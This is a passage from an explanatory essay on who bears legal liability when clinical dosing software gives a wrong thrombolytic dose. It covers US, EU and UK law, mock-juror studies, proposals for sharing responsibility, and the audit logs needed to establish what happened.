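The probability that the error caused her injury exceeds 50% only if the error more than doubled her risk. Suppose her risk was 1.5% with 30 mg and 2.5% with 50 mg. The probability is then 40%, and her claim fails even though everyone agrees that the dose was wrong. If the risk with 50 mg was 4%, the probability is 63% and she can succeed. Nobody has precise figures for patients of her weight, so much of the case would depend on expert witnesses. Courts make some exceptions to this test, and some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

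### The United States

American courts judge clinicians by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field would have done in the circumstances. Following or overriding a program's recommendation does not by itself determine whether a clinician was negligent. The standard can change as practice changes, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that it may come to include the use of AI.

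Courts have decided few claims about clinical software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) screened 803 cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, some of them outside medicine. Claimants often failed because they could show that the software had gone wrong but could not identify a specific design fault. Most states also require them to show that a reasonable, safer design was possible. The 55 kg woman could meet both requirements by pointing to the missing test in the code. She would find it much harder if a neural network had misread her ECG.

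The decided case closest to one about a harmful default is *Lowe v. Cerner*, which concerned a hospital's electronic ordering system. After operating on Michael Taylor, his surgeon wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously. Boranian (2022) recounts that she chose "once" and "daily" from the drop-down menus, and that the system set the time to its default of 10:00 and displayed it correctly on the confirmation screen. Monitoring was therefore due to start the next morning instead of immediately, and Taylor suffered brain damage. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), his grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued the developer for $50 million.

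The trial court ruled for the developer in 2020. Yeary (2020) defends that ruling, noting that the hospital had configured the system itself and used it for six years before the injury. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed with the ruling. *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports their view that a jury could reasonably find two design defects. The appeal court therefore sent the case back without finding the developer liable. Its opinion in *Lowe v. Cerner Corp* is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

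In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, doctors followed heart-screening software that classed a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. Mello and Guha report that the claim against the doctors could go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence agreement left the final decision to the doctors. A developer of tenecteplase dosing software could include the same term in its contract.

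It is also unclear whether software counts as a product. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) notes that most American decisions have not treated intangible information as a product, but describes the question as far from settled after *Lowe*.

The learned-intermediary doctrine can also protect a developer. Under it, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. If the developer had clearly told doctors that a blank weight produced 50 mg, the woman could not claim that it should have warned her directly. The doctrine does not protect a developer who warned nobody, and it usually does not defeat a claim that the design itself was unsafe. Its application to dosing software is uncertain, because the hospital, rather than the doctor, often chooses the program and receives the warnings.

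Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that pre-emption blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has been through premarket approval, FDA's full review for high-risk devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims about a device cleared by the shorter 510(k) route. A cleared dosing program would therefore get much less protection than an approved one, and a hospital's unregulated order form would get none. As a result, a patient might have the fewest claims against the maker of the most thoroughly reviewed product. She could still allege that the maker had broken FDA's requirements, or sue the doctor or hospital for negligence.

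### The European Union

The woman's position would be stronger under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date one day earlier. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

Software is now expressly a product. The manufacturer of a defective one is liable without proof of carelessness, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Several articles bear directly on the missing weight:

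| Article | Rule | Effect on the woman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence | She could obtain the code, the test results and earlier complaints |
| 10 | The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds that evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage | A dose calculated from an empty field may count as an obvious malfunction |
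| 10 | Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect | The developer would have to show that she might well have bled on 30 mg |
| 13 | Another person's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability | The developer could not pay her less because the doctor missed the error |
| 15 | A contract cannot limit liability to the injured person | The licence term that helped the developer in *Sampson* would not work |

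The developer can rebut each presumption. Even so, under the second rule in Article 10, the uncertainty about the cause in the calculation above now counts against the developer. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This would help a patient harmed by a neural network.

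A hospital can also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. A hospital that replaced the missing-weight warning with a 50 mg default might fall under the modification rule. But "putting into service" means first use in the course of a commercial activity, so a public hospital that wrote its own form could argue that the directive does not cover it, and courts will have to decide whether it does.

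The directive applies through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before that deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and another twelve states as having drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, so a patient suing only the developer might be able to obtain the hospital's log. The Irish government had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state is late, a patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

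These rules help with claims against manufacturers. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that someone was careless in using AI. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025. A claim that the doctor or hospital was negligent therefore still depends on each country's own law.

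### The United Kingdom

A patient treated in an English NHS hospital would normally claim against the trust that runs it, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. NHS Resolution, a public body, pays the damages from a scheme that trusts pay into, so the doctor and nurse do not pay. The scheme does not cover proceedings before their professional regulators, so many clinicians also belong to a defence organisation such as Medical Protection.

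To decide whether the doctor was negligent, an English court asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. It would be hard to find experts who support giving a weight-based drug without a measured or estimated weight for the patient. The General Medical Council applies its usual professional standards to doctors who use AI, so a doctor has to be able to justify accepting a recommendation. The hospital also has a statutory duty of candour. It must tell the woman or her family what happened, apologise, and give them the results of its inquiries.

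A claim against the developer is less certain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but Parliament wrote it with tangible goods in mind. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on changing this. Its *Product liability* proposes to include software and AI systems, with a presumption of defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so existing law will apply for some time. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the new EU directive must also take effect in Northern Ireland.

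### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Doctors can also cause harm by ignoring a correct recommendation. In Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck*, Medical Protection warns that clinicians may face a negligence claim for rejecting sound advice and a damages claim for following bad advice.

Causation is easier to prove when a doctor wrongly gives a thrombolytic than when a doctor wrongly withholds one. If a patient without a clot receives tenecteplase and bleeds into the brain, the drug almost certainly caused the bleed. Suppose instead that a doctor rejects a correct recommendation to give the drug and the patient dies of the heart attack. If the drug would have lowered the risk of death from 10% to 7%, the chance that it would have saved this patient is only 30%, so the family's claim would probably fail. A doctor who worries mainly about lawsuits therefore has a reason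 to withhold the drug.

Alexander Stremitzer and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to consider one of four scenarios in which an AI suggested a drug dose and the patient was harmed, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. The suggested dose was either standard or non-standard, and the doctor either followed or rejected it. Healthcare IT News reports that participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting a standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI suggested a non-standard dose, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting it.

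This is some comfort to doctors who follow software, but less so to the woman's doctor. Participants knew whether the dose was standard, while her doctor did not check, and a lawyer would present that failure to check as the negligent act.

Two later studies concern radiologists. In the first, Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the case, one without any AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had spotted the problem. They were less likely to do so if they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

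The second study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, is closer to thrombolysis. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the case involved a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a thrombolytic, which made the bleeding worse. The study had 282 participants. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's alert already visible. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and again after the alert. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

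In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk by having doctors read the ECG before the software does, whether or not this prevents any errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first did not improve doctors' scores.

Mock jurors read a short scenario on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. Many claims also settle before trial, and in England a judge decides almost all negligence claims without a jury. So the studies are better evidence of how blame might shift than of how often a patient would win. They also concern only doctors, so they don't show how jurors would judge the developer, the hospital or the nurse.

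### Who ought to bear the responsibility

One long-standing view is that the clinician who signs the order is responsible for it. The Hospitalist quotes an adviser saying that clinicians remain liable for a bad decision "even if AI is driving that". The clinician can see the patient and refuse to give the drug, and patients benefit from having one person who cannot pass the decision to someone else. This argument is strong when anyone can check the dose against a five-row table, but much weaker when an AI reports an occlusion from ECG features that the doctor cannot see, because signing the order does not give the doctor a way to check the AI's finding.

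The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the opposite danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system, even one with little control, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Brand (2026), in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*, gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Many people had shaped that system, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

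*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) applies a related idea to medicine. *Sampson* shows how this can happen, because the claim against the doctors continued after the court had dismissed one against the developer. But this risk does not justify excusing clinicians from checks they can easily make. In the NHS, the trust also bears most of the cost, though a clinician can still lose a licence or a reputation. If the law protected clinicians without making developers easier to sue, an injured patient might have nobody to claim from.

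A third approach is to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The developer would answer for the code, the hospital for its settings and staffing, and the doctor for finding out the patient's weight. Mello and Guha suggest writing this kind of division into contracts, with developers paying for errors in the output and hospitals for misuse. This seems the fairest approach to the woman's case, but the empty weight field makes it hard to apply, because the developer could call the missing weight misuse while the hospital called the 50 mg dose an output error. They would have to agree in the contract who pays when an input is missing. Joint liability, under which the patient can recover the full amount from any one responsible party, at least keeps that dispute between the companies and the hospital.

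No-fault compensation would pay the woman without requiring her to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand has long covered injuries from medical treatment this way. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that state health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France pay claims and then try to recover the money from manufacturers. At a German parliamentary hearing, a consumer federation suggested setting up a fund, not financed by the state, if future incidents showed a need for one, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026).

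Such a scheme still needs a rule about which injuries qualify. If it paid for every brain haemorrhage after thrombolysis, most of the money would go to patients who had received the right dose, but if it covered only avoidable haemorrhages, the woman's claim would again depend on whether 30 mg would have spared her. Compensation also does not correct the program. The scheme would need to report the fault to the developer and recover some of the cost from them, or the developer would have less reason to fix it.

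### The record that makes attribution possible

All these approaches depend on finding out what happened, which is impossible from the final order alone. An order for "Tenecteplase 50 mg" looks the same whether the program used an empty field, a colleague entered 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, or the doctor deliberately chose the dose.

| What to record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Each input at that moment, its source, and any empty fields | Whether the program or the doctor had a weight |
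| Versions of the software, dose table and local settings, with the author of each change | Whether the developer or the hospital created the default |
| The output exactly as the screen displayed it, including warnings | What the doctor and nurse could have noticed |
| Times of display, acceptance, phone calls and injection | The order of events, and how long each person had |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Why someone rejected or changed a recommendation |
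| What the remote adviser saw and heard | Whether the adviser approved the diagnosis, the dose or both |
| The drug, batch and volume injected | Whether the nurse gave what the doctor ordered |

Someone has to enter the contents of the phone call by hand. After an incident, the hospital should preserve the log, the settings and the vial before anyone installs an update. The developer should keep its own copies of each version. Under the new EU directive, if a developer cannot or will not produce relevant evidence, a court may presume that the product was defective.

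Staff may worry that the log will become a tool for blaming them, and a record of a four-second acceptance could be used that way. The same record could also show that the screen gave them no warning. For the 55 kg woman, the useful entries might be:

```
14:06:10  weight: EMPTY; no estimate entered
14:06:11  output: tenecteplase 50 mg, single bolus; no warning shown
          software 4.2; hospital settings 7, default changed 3 March
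14:06:15  dose accepted by emergency doctor
14:07:02  cardiologist told: "STEMI, giving 50 of tenecteplase"
14:08:40  10 mL injected
```

The log has to show that the weight field was empty when the doctor ordered the dose, even if someone fills it in later. If ward staff weigh the patient the next morning and the system overwrites the blank with 55 kg, it will look to investigators as if the doctor ordered 50 mg with the correct weight on the screen.
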